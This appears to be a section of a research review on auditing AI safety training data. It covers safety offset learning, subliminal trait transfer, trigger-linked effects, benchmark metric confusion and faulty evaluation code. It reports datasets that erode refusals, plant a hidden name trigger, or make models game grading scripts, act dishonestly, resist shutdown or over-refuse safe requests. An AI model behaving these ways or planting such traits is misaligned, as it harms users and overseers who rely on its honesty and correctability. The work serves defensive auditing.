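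In earlier work, *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) sorted more than 8,600 refusals from public training datasets by the reason for refusing, such as privacy or a missing skill. They varied the form only when generating synthetic refusals to train a classifier, with shorter, longer, more empathetic and "soft" versions. The soft versions decline without saying no. An audit could label refusals by both reason and form.

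Repetition can only be seen by comparing rows, but it is easy to measure. A program can count how often each opening occurs in the targets, separately for harmful and benign prompts, and list any risky words that nearly always occur with a refusal. A small sample is enough to find heavy repetition. If 48 of 60 sampled refusals share an opening, the share in the full set is probably between 68% and 88%.

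Nobody has established how much repetition is too much, and a shared opening is not always harmful. Si and colleagues, in one version of their experiment, had each model write its own reasons after seeing five examples that all began "This query asks for". Many of the resulting targets probably opened the same way, but over-refusal still fell. Perhaps that opening did little harm because it leads into a description of what the user wants.

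Not every developer should switch to reasons only. Some behaviour policies, including those of Mu and colleagues, require a stated refusal for certain requests, and users may need a plain statement that the model won't help. Kim and Kim's results suggest that such a developer could put that statement at the end of the target. Llama answered 60% of safe prompts when trained this way, fewer than with reasons alone (71%) but many more than with the usual order.

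## Data that passes a content audit and still changes behaviour

A rubric that records where refusals appear and how often they repeat still covers only features that an auditor can find in the text. In three recent lines of work, models' behaviour changed after researchers trained them on data in which a careful reader would have found nothing harmful. The change depended on how the starting model treated the prompts, which model had written the targets, or what other data went into the same training run.

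### Harmless answers to prompts the model refused

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, took ordinary instructions and answers and reworded the instructions so that a particular chat model became more likely to refuse them. They left the answers unchanged. One row pairs a question about why people saw Abraham Lincoln's election as unprecedented with a short history answer as the target. A guard model had already removed the 8.7% of pairs in which it classified the prompt or the answer as harmful.

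They then audited the data with another guard model, Llama Guard, which flagged nothing. A human auditor would probably have flagged nothing either, because the prompts, though sometimes awkwardly worded, ask about topics like decision trees, trade policy and a film about space.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three small chat models on 1,000 such rows. A grader scored the models' responses to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its first row covers a set of ordinary examples that earlier researchers had picked because they resembled harmful data inside the model.

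| Training data | Rows flagged by Llama Guard | Prompts refused before training | Harm score on AdvBench after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected ordinary examples | 0.0% | 2.0% | 1.59 |
| Reworded prompts, harmless answers | 0.0% | 34.2% | 2.82 |
| Openly harmful examples | 100.0% | 98.0% | 4.64 |

The model had scored 1.01 before any of this training. The other two models reached 2.56 and 2.08 after training on reworded prompts, and scores also rose on two other benchmarks. After training, 94% of Llama's responses to AdvBench contained no stock refusal phrase, up from 1%. That figure overstates the damage, because the average harm score was below 3, so many of those responses gave little real help. The change would have been hard to notice in ordinary use, because the model refused 3.5% of a set of everyday instructions, up from 3.0%.

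Openly harmful data trains a model to answer questions it would have refused. The reworded prompts train the same change using only harmless questions, and Wang and colleagues argue that the model generalises it to harmful ones. The relevant property is therefore how far the target differs from what the starting model would have done. The same row can change one model very little and another a lot, and an auditor can't tell which from the text alone.

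Their clearest evidence comes from four sets of 100 rows with identical answers and differently worded prompts.

| Prompts the starting model refused | 6% | 18% | 49% | 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score after training | 1.07 | 1.62 | 1.72 | 2.03 |

With the original prompts, the score was 1.00. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small difference between 1.62 and 1.72 may be noise. But an audit of the targets would have given the same result for all four sets.

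Wang and colleagues also replaced the answers with refusals, which should have removed the effect if their explanation is right. The two models trained this way stopped complying with harmful requests, but they also refused 66.5% and 100% of everyday instructions, so the result doesn't show whether the explanation is right.

The effect depends on how much of the data consists of reworded prompts. In a fixed set of 1,000 rows, raising their share from 10% to 100% raised the smallest model's rate of responses without a refusal phrase from 11% to 94%, and its harm score from 1.33 to 2.47. Most of the increase came above a share of 70%. But when Wang and colleagues kept all 1,000 reworded prompts and added up to 2,000 dialogue summaries or mathematics problems, the rate stayed at 79% or more in seven of eight mixtures, although reworded prompts made up only a third of the largest mixtures. The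 number of reworded prompts therefore seems to matter as well as their share, as Souly and colleagues found for openly harmful targets. Dilution reduced the harm score more than the rate, to between 1.53 and 2.43.

### A trait passed on through unrelated text

The generator can also leave a mark on its targets that no reader would notice. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes an effect called subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait of the teacher model that wrote its training data, even though the data is unrelated to the trait.

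*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any reference to owls and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Broadly misaligned teachers, which gave harmful or hostile answers on many subjects, also passed this behaviour on through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

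Cloud and colleagues also prove a result about why the subject of the data matters so little. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, sets out a simple version for a student trained to match a teacher's numerical outputs. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then shift by Δ as it acquires a trait. Its outputs on any prompt shift by about JΔ, where J records how much each output changes with each weight. The student's first training step is then approximately

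step ≈ η · average(JᵀJ) · Δ

where η is the step size and the average runs over the training prompts. Multiplying the step by Δ shows how far it points in the teacher's direction:

Δ · step ≈ η · average(‖JΔ‖²) ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The argument holds only if the two models share a starting point, because otherwise Δ doesn't describe the difference between them. It also doesn't guarantee that the trait will appear, since the overlap may be tiny.

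Numbers are unusual training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love a particular animal and then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects as faithfully as possible. One grader discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. A second grader checked the remaining paraphrases in the sets with the strongest effects and rejected about 2%. Students trained on 10,000 paraphrases preferred dolphins 19.1 points more often, and eagles 11.1 points more often, than students trained on paraphrases from the same model without the instruction.

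The results were similar when the sentences insulted the animal, with gains of 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. An auditor reading those targets would, if anything, have expected the student to dislike dolphins. But only two of the five animals showed a strong effect. Wolves and elephants gained 2 to 3 points, and the gain for owls was not statistically significant. Gisler and colleagues inspected paraphrases that the second grader had flagged, but did not have people check systematically whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning. Liking dolphins is also a much simpler trait than being willing to help with crimes.

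The main limit on the effect is its dependence on a shared base model. *Subliminal Learning*, the earlier summary by Cloud and colleagues, states that the effect occurs only when teacher and student have the same one, but later work has found exceptions. Madl removed a single-word name from what the student was trained to predict, and the student's probability of producing that name still rose to 0.40 on average. This kind of transfer did not require the same starting weights because it relied on similarities between words that different models learn alike. The effect can also be fragile. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which the trait disappeared when the system prompt in testing differed from the one in training.

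### Clean data that brings out a hidden effect

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data strengthens what a bad source teaches instead of diluting it. They told Qwen3-8B to reply only in German and had it write lists of numbers for prompts from a user called Michael. The same model, without that instruction, wrote clean lists for other users. None of the lists contained any German. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on the lists and asked it everyday questions.

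| Training data | German replies to prompts naming Michael |
|---|---|
| 5,000 of Michael's lists | 0% |
| The same 5,000, for as many training steps as the largest mixture | 0% |
| Twenty times as many of Michael's lists | At most 4.0% |
| 5,000 of Michael's lists and 100,000 clean ones | 72.0% |

Prompts that gave another name, or none, never got a reply in German. When Clarke and colleagues fixed the total at 30,000 rows, the rate of German replies peaked at 58.7% when Michael's lists made up 30% of the data, and was zero when the data was all clean or all Michael's. When they removed names from every prompt, the German replies disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

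They found the same pattern with misalignment. The bad rows showed an assistant gaming the way its work was scored, under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. Developers sometimes add such a prompt, a technique called inoculation prompting, hoping the model will link the bad behaviour to the instruction and behave well without it. The clean rows were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary system prompt.

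After training on 970 bad rows, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 20% of the 970 rows were bad, the rate was 15.7%, so about 190 bad rows raised it more than 970 had. With the same 20% mix, the rate under the ordinary system prompt was 4.5%. There were only three runs per setting, and Clarke and colleagues report each at its worst point in training, so the exact rates are less certain than the pattern. The pattern also appeared in a small image classifier, where clean examples raised the rate of a planted error from 9.8% to 60.5%.

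In their explanation, Michael's lists always combine the number task with the name, so those lists alone can't show which of the two calls for German. The clean lists have the task without the name, and they show that the task alone doesn't call for German, which points to the name. Similarly, if every parcel from a shop arrives late with the same courier, the customer can't tell whether the shop or the courier is at fault. If other couriers deliver the shop's parcels on time, that points to the first courier.

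Clarke and colleagues express this as a regression with one feature for the task and one for the trigger. A penalty on large coefficients makes it cheaper to credit the task, which is the more prominent feature. The share of the trait that appears in a conversation with the trigger but without the task is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c))

where nₚ is the number of bad rows, n_c the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean rows resemble the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c are the strength of the penalty on the task and on the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 bad rows alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean rows raises it to 76%, while unrelated rows leave it at 3%.

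The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. When mathematics problems replaced the clean rows in the misalignment test, the rate fell to 6.0%; with general instructions, it was 9.7%. But this explanation doesn't cover everything, because Gemma-3-4b-it, another small model, learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 of his lists with no clean data.

A trial run has to use the whole training mixture, because files that pass a check separately can still change behaviour when combined. In the German experiment, a developer might reasonably read a sample of each file, train a small model on that file alone and approve it when nothing happens, but the combined data would still produce the behaviour. The tests also have to include whatever distinguishes one file from another, such as a name or a system prompt. Otherwise the developer would see only the 0% from the control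 prompts.

### How well readers predict side effects

A more attentive reader might have foreseen some of this. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested how well people can predict such effects. They used an automated search to find small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in another area. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 (72%) still showed the intended effect when a stronger grader rescored the trained model's responses.

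Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read examples from some of 64 such datasets and, for each dataset, picked one of eight behaviours that they thought training would make more common. They were right 63% of the time, and a frontier language model was right 86% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many of the datasets induced several of the eight behaviours.

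Both figures look worse beside the simple strategy of always answering that a dataset made the model more likely to resist being shut down. That was true of about 67% of the datasets, so the strategy would have beaten the researchers. The frontier model often gave that answer too. When only the behaviour that each dataset was built to produce is counted, the frontier model scored 57% and the researchers 21%, against 12.5% by chance. The frontier model can evidently detect something in the data that people miss. But the researchers spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and an auditor with more time might do better, though the auditor would have no list of eight behaviours to choose from.

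Ye and colleagues also cite a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills. It looked like ordinary training data but made the model more dishonest, and this was discovered only after the model's release. Anthropic used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8.

### Provenance records and tests of the generator

Gisler and colleagues suggest responding to subliminal learning by keeping provenance records and by testing the generator itself, neither of which depends on reading the text.

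A useful record would give, for each row, the model and version that wrote the target, the base model behind it, and the system prompt it used. A developer could then check whether teacher and student share a base model, and could find and remove every row from a generator that later turned out to be faulty. Choosing a generator from a different family would avoid most of the known cases, but it can lead to more over-refusal. In the political refusal experiments, over-refusal fell greatly when Qwen3-8B's own harmless answers replaced another model's.

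Records would also help when files from different sources are combined. Clarke and colleagues suggest first removing or standardising features that mark a single source, such as its templates or tags. They haven't tested this, but it follows from their finding that the effect disappeared without the name.

The developer can test the generator by running it through the benchmarks they would use on the finished model. The generator should have the same system prompt as when it wrote the targets, because in most of these experiments the prompt was the source of the trait. These tests can detect only the traits they measure, and the student may not inherit quite the same trait as the generator. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), a teacher told to prefer emerald raised the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of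 answering "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 comparisons, the trait that gained most was not the teacher's own. A developer worried about one kind of harm should therefore also test for related kinds.

A generator may also behave badly only when something triggers it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that fine-tunes a small part of a suspect model on a fixed set of examples, which can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know the trigger. The method has worked so far in controlled settings, but nobody has compared it thoroughly with other audits.

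Madl argues that no single audit can cover every way a trait passes from teacher to student. In a toy image network, a measurement taken before training predicted how much the student would inherit, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. The same measurement did not work for the single-word names in language models, but scanning the trained student for words that had become unusually likely could find them. In two model families, sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, passed to students at about 63% of its strength in the teacher, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected it. A clean result from the wrong audit could leave a developer more confident than if they had run no audit.

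### Comparing targets with the starting model

Reworded prompts can be checked by running the starting model on every prompt and listing the rows where it refuses but the target answers. A program can do this for a whole dataset at modest cost. It would have flagged about a third of Wang and colleagues' rows, compared with 2% of the selected ordinary examples. Counting only outright refusals understates the difference between the two sets. Even where the model answered a reworded prompt, a standard refusal sentence had become more probable in 99.7% of cases, so it is better to measure that probability too.

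A large gap doesn't always do harm. Across nine small test sets, the share of prompts that the model initially refused hardly predicted its harmful compliance after training (a rank correlation of 0.10). In some sets, the model could apparently learn a narrow rule about the prompts without changing its other refusals. The check is therefore more useful for choosing rows to test in a trial training run than for choosing rows to delete.

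A content audit wouldn't detect a subliminal trait, because the targets look like what the starting model would have written anyway. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), Hu, Koyejo and Potts instead search for a system prompt that makes the starting model most likely to produce the dataset. They prove that, in theory, the prompt that generated the data fits it best. On number lists from teacher models with a favourite animal, their method named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. A closely related earlier method did so in 17, and seven others in none. All 20 runs used data that carried a trait, so they don't measure how often the method gives false alarms. The method also recovered traits from some datasets that had no effect on the student model, so a positive result doesn't show that training on the data would do damage.

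Egan and colleagues look for an unknown trait in the weights. Their method needs several datasets on different tasks from one generator. The developer fine-tunes the same starting model on each dataset separately and records how the weights change. What the model learns about a particular task should differ between datasets, while a trait of the generator should appear in all of them to much the same degree. The estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

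S⁻¹ · Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S describes how much the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by the inverse of S plays down whatever varies. The developer can then exaggerate that direction in the model and read what it writes. In these experiments, it began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions.

For owls and butterflies, removing the direction eliminated the preference in each of five tasks without harming performance. Egan and colleagues give no overall success or failure rate for identifying an unknown trait, and they tested only animal preferences in one 7-billion-parameter model. The method always returns a direction, even if there is no trait to find. Egan and colleagues also assume the trait appears consistently in every dataset, and they leave traits that depend on a trigger, such as Michael's name, to future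 work.

### How ordinary safety datasets compare

None of the three lines of work used a developer's actual safety dataset, so we can only compare the conditions. Data meant to reduce over-refusal comes closest to safety offset learning, because it pairs answers with harmless prompts that the model tends to refuse. Some of the earlier results look like a mild form of the effect. When López-Ávila and colleagues added harmless political questions, refusal of harmful political questions fell by about 4 points.

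A large effect seems unlikely in a typical mixed dataset. Refusals of harmful prompts should counteract it, although Wang and colleagues' dilution tests didn't include any. Data that hadn't been optimised against the model also had a smaller effect, with harm scores of 1.27 for plain paraphrases of the prompts and 1.55 for prompts rewritten in an overly cautious style, compared with 2.47 for the optimised prompts. The risk is probably greater when a company fine-tunes a finished chat model only on answers to harmless questions it tends to refuse, such as questions about malware, and includes no refusals.

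Many safety datasets meet the main condition for subliminal learning, since developers often have a model write its own targets. Qwen3-8B wrote the political refusals under an added instruction that was removed before training, and the Beam developers removed their safety policy from the prompt in the same way. Training a model on prompted responses without the prompt is a standard way to make an instruction permanent, and Hu and colleagues point out that subliminal learning from a prompted teacher is a special case of this method. The student learns the instruction's intended effect and might also learn any side effects. However, a generator can only pass on an unwanted trait that it already has. The most likely source is a variant of the same base model that picked up a fault in other training, and provenance records and generator tests are well suited to that case.

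Homeopathic learning needs three things: a source with an unwanted trait, a feature that marks that source's rows, and similar clean rows from other sources. Developers often combine files with different templates and system prompts, so the last two conditions are probably common. Developers who use inoculation prompting meet all three on purpose, because they train on bad behaviour under a distinctive instruction. They should test the finished model under that instruction and similar ones. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, a prompt that resembled but did not match the original raised the rate of misaligned answers from 5.0% to 9.5%.

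## Do better audit scores mean better trained models?

Developers audit training data largely because they expect cleaner data to produce a better model. The safety studies described so far seldom test this, because few compare an audit score with the performance of a model trained on the same rows. Three studies from other fields (programming problems, mathematical proofs and text classification) come closer to testing it, but their results apply to safety targets only by analogy. A test or a reference answer can often settle whether a program or proof is correct, whereas the right response to a borderline request depends on the developer's policy.

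### An audit that found a removable defect

In *Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models called X-Coder to solve competitive programming problems, using only machine-written problems, solutions and tests. Because the tests came without known answers, language models wrote several solutions to each problem, and the most common output on each test became its expected output. A program then picked the solution that did best on those tests as the training target.

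The team read a random sample of 150 problems and judged 90% of them well defined. The chosen solution was wrong in 12.7% of cases (19 problems, interval 8% to 19%). The expected test outputs were also wrong in 12.7% of cases, and 94% of those incorrect labels arose because the problem asked for a function without specifying any printed output, which left the expected outputs blank. Wu and colleagues added a filter that rejects this pattern, but the faulty solutions had no such simple fix. If the 94% refers to problems, the filter would remove about 18 of the 19 problems with wrong expected outputs, leaving one among the remaining 132, or 0.8% (interval 0.1% to 4.2%).

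The audit also shows why a report should say what its error rate counts. On an older dataset with known answers, solutions chosen by the same selection method failed 7.85% of individual tests, and 15% of the solutions failed at least one test. The human readers counted whole solutions, so the 12.7% should be compared with the 15%.

Automatic verification improved the trained model. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.4% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench after training on 64,000 verified solutions, and 47.0% after training on the same number of unverified ones. This comparison measures the effect of the voting and selection, so it doesn't show how much the human audit and its filter helped.

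### Auditing the labels for a proof checker

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without an audit. In its system, one model reads a proposed proof and lists possible errors, and a second model, the validator, decides whether each is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof.

Training the validator requires examples of serious errors. Some of the errors that the first model lists in an invalid proof will be trivial or not errors at all, so treating them all as serious would mislabel some examples. Labeling every response from a model without safety training as harmful would cause the same problem in safety data. Nie and colleagues instead had a model with access to a reference answer judge each listed error five times, and kept only the errors it judged serious at least three times.

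The table gives the share of invalid proofs that the system rejected when it was allowed to mistakenly reject at most 5% of the valid ones.

| Test set | Invalid proofs | Untrained validator | Trained, no audit | Trained, with audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 58 | 70.4% | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 163 | 84.7% | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 59 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |

The audit improved the result by 4.8, 0.6 and 2.3 percentage points, or about three proofs, one proof and one proof. The paper gives standard deviations of 0.7 to 2.6 points for these rates, but they measure only the variation between repeated votes by the same validators on the same proofs. A new set of proofs or a second training run could change the results by more. If the audit had made no difference and three proofs had changed verdict by chance, there would be a one in eight chance that all three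 moved in the right direction.

The 5% limit adds to the uncertainty. The test sets contain 50, 37 and 35 valid proofs, so the system could wrongly reject only two, one and one, respectively. Nie and colleagues set the rejection threshold on the test proofs themselves. A few proofs can change a score greatly. For example, the untrained validator's score on Putnam100 falls from 70.4% to zero if the system is not allowed to reject any valid proof.

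All three gains are in the same direction, so auditing probably helped a little. But most of the improvement on Putnam100 came from training on unaudited labels, and on Hard2Verify both trained validators did slightly worse than the untrained one. Unlike a sample audit, this one checked every listed error in the invalid proofs and dropped the ones that failed. From a sample, the team could only have learned whether such a filter was worth building.

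### Five datasets ranked twice

Ha Xuan, Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility*, tested whether audit scores can predict which dataset will train the best model. They used eight settings, pairing each of two tasks, sorting news by topic and judging sentiment, with each of four languages, Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. In each setting, a language model wrote a pool of labelled examples, and five methods each selected 64 of them. They then trained a small classifier on each selection together with the same 64 real examples.

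A second language model judged whether the labels in each selection were correct. The trained score is macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each class, then averages over the classes. The best possible score is 1. Both score columns are averages over the eight settings.

| Selection method | Labels judged correct | Trained score | Audit rank | Trained rank | Squared difference |
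|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter, then ranking (CoSDA-V2) | 90.4% | 0.163 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Judged quality (AlpaGasus) | 89.0% | 0.202 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Quality, complexity and diversity (DEITA) | 86.9% | 0.128 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Strict filter, then random choice (CoSDA-EQ) | 83.6% | 0.133 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| First 64 examples written | 76.7% | 0.167 | 5 | 2 | 9 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two rankings agree. With n items and no ties, it is

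ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. It is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. The squared differences in the table add up to 18, so ρ is 1 − 108/120, or 0.10.

Averaging first could hide agreement within individual settings, so Ha Xuan and colleagues also calculated the correlation separately for each one. The eight values average 0.04. Four are positive, including 0.90 for Hausa sentiment and 0.87 for Swahili news, and four are negative. In this experiment, label accuracy was almost no help in predicting which dataset would train the best classifier.

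The experiment is too weak to show that this holds generally. With only five items to rank, a correlation varies widely by chance. If the eight settings were independent and the rankings unrelated, the average would have a standard error of about 0.18, so a true average of 0.3 would be compatible with the result. The team trained each model once, with one random seed. The audit ranking is also uncertain, because the top two methods differ by about seven rows in 512 and nobody checked the grader's verdicts against human labels.

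Many of the classifiers also did little better than one that always gives the same answer. On a test with three equally common labels, such a classifier would score 0.17, and the best method in the table averaged 0.20. In three of the eight settings, nearly all the classifiers had the same score, so their ranks there mean very little. Without those three settings, the correlation between the averaged rankings rises from 0.10 to 0.50, which is more favourable to audits. Ha Xuan and colleagues still argue that the mismatch is stronger in the remaining five settings, because AlpaGasus extends its lead over CoSDA-V2.

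The team suggests that strict filters may remove examples the classifier needs. CoSDA-V2 rejected an example if a small edit meant to reverse its label did not have the expected effect on another classifier. Only 33% of Amharic examples passed that check, compared with 53% to 59% in the other languages. On Amharic news, CoSDA-V2 scored 0.105, while taking the first 64 examples scored 0.286. Eight settings are too few to confirm the explanation, and the team did not test it by changing the filter alone. Strict filtering may also have removed needed examples when Lee and colleagues kept only prompts with five safe responses out of five.

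These studies support using audits to find and remove specific faults, but give little support for choosing one fairly clean dataset over another because its audit score is slightly better. A developer who has to choose would do better to train a small model on each dataset and test both models.

### What "refusal rate" measures

A benchmark evaluation measures the combined effect of the targets, the prompts missing from the data, the starting model and any later training. It can therefore reveal problems that a target audit misses, such as the 74% over-refusal rate of the model trained on verified political refusals. The reliability of the result still depends on the quality of the benchmark.

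*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks published since 2018 and records how each defines its measurements. Four of them have metrics with similar names but different purposes.

| Benchmark | Name of the metric | Behaviour it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyPrompts | Refusal rate | Refusing harmful requests |
| OR-Bench | Over-refusal rate | Refusing safe requests |
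| T3 | Wise refusal rate | Declining to answer when the evidence is uncertain |
| MedSafetyBench | Compliance rate | Following medical ethics |

If a report gives only a model's "refusal rate" of 90%, a reader can't tell whether that is good. The meaning of "attack success rate" also varies by benchmark. It may count every successful attack, count each kind of attack once, or account for how harmful the response was. Solanke chose these examples to illustrate the problem and did not count how many of the 195 benchmarks have conflicting definitions.

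Separate averages for safety and helpfulness can also overstate how often a model gets both right. Solanke describes a benchmark called NESSiE that pairs a task where the model must withhold information with one where it should provide it. The model passes only if it handles both correctly. A model that succeeds on 90% of each kind of task could pass as few as 80% of the pairs if its failures all fall in different pairs.

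Coverage is another limit, since Solanke found that 165 of the 195 benchmarks are in English only. A developer whose model serves Arabic speakers can't assume that a good result in English applies to Arabic. Solanke also classified 137 of the code repositories as stale.

### Results produced by the testing program

The code that runs a benchmark can produce a misleading result even when the benchmark is sound. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) edited the questions in five safety benchmarks and tested two 7-billion-parameter models on them. Rewording a question should not change the score, but changing what the question is about usually should. The researchers kept finding faults in their own code, several of which had already produced believable numbers.

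The CrowS-Pairs benchmark contains pairs of sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other. The evaluation program had marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so a model called Mistral got a score of 0.99, which looked like excellent fairness, by choosing the stereotype almost every time. The stereotyped sentence was also always the first option, so a habit of picking the first option could have given the same score.

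In another test, the program searched the model's text for an answer but could read only 44% of the responses, and it marked the other 56% wrong. The same fault could make an over-refusing model look good. If a program could read 44% of responses and counted the rest as answers, a true over-refusal rate of 25% would appear as 11%, assuming refusals were as easy to read as other responses.

Li and colleagues introduced another fault while fixing an earlier one. Their program for ToxiGen, a benchmark on toxic language, compared the probabilities of two possible answers but used only the 50 most likely next tokens. For most questions neither answer was among them, so the program defaulted to the more common label. Rewording the questions then appeared to have no effect at all, which could be mistaken for stability. They found the mistake only when they checked the stored probabilities.

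Li and colleagues also counted refusals on XSTest by searching for ten phrase patterns. Nobody had compared the results with human judgments, so they drew no conclusion from one XSTest result that had passed their other checks. A single case study with 200 questions per benchmark can't show how common such faults are, but reading a few dozen raw responses beside their scores would have caught at least the first two faults. They recommend publishing every fault found, with the wrong number it produced and how much the correction changed it.

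### Good scores from faulty data

Even a correctly measured benchmark score is weak evidence of whether the training data is clean, because models can evidently learn a great deal from data with many errors. A 7-billion-parameter X-Coder model went from 17.5% to 60.3% on LiveCodeBench after training on synthetic solutions, although the audit had found about one in eight of them wrong before the final filtering. Training on unaudited labels likewise raised the proof checker's score on Putnam100 from 70.4% to 84.8%.

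A benchmark also covers only a small part of what people might ask. Suppose 30 faulty targets teach a model to give dangerous advice about one medicine. If none of the test prompts mentions that medicine, the score may not change. The trigger phrases that Souly and colleagues planted are an extreme case of this.

Some faults in the training data can raise a model's benchmark score. If benchmark prompts have leaked into the training set, the model may do well because it has already seen them. Ha Xuan and colleagues rejected one Yoruba example because it shared a ten-word sequence with benchmark text. Wu and colleagues compared their training prompts with LiveCodeBench and found that no prompt contained more than 6.9% of the 13-token sequences in any test problem. Safety developers can run the same comparison before training, though it won't detect a prompt that has been thoroughly reworded.

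Finally, a trained model's score applies only to that model and that training run. Other training data may have hidden the effect of the bad targets, and a developer who reuses the file with a different starting model could get a different result, even if a content audit flags nothing. The developer should keep the audit results with the file and test each new model trained on it.

### Matching the evidence to the question

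The table sets out what a developer would need in order to answer five common questions.

| Question | Evidence needed | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Is this file usable? | Program checks of every row for broken formats, missing fields and overlap with benchmark prompts; a comparison with the planned list of files and prompts; a small sample read by people | A good benchmark score from a model trained on it |
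| How common is this defect? | A random sample from the relevant stratum, labelled by people against a written rubric and reported with its counts and interval | The number of rows a grader flagged, or the results of a targeted search |
| Did removing the defect improve the model? | Models trained the same way on data with and without the defect, with several random seeds and the same tests | A higher audit score |
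| Will the model over-refuse? | The trained model's responses to safe prompts kept out of training, including borderline ones and ones that resemble the harmful training prompts; a refusal detector checked against human labels | A low share of over-refusing targets, or tests on harmful prompts alone |
| Will it resist adversarial prompts? | Attacks on the final model, including conversations with several turns, custom system prompts and attempts that adapt to its replies; people reading a sample of the responses | Clean targets, or a high refusal rate on plainly worded harmful requests |
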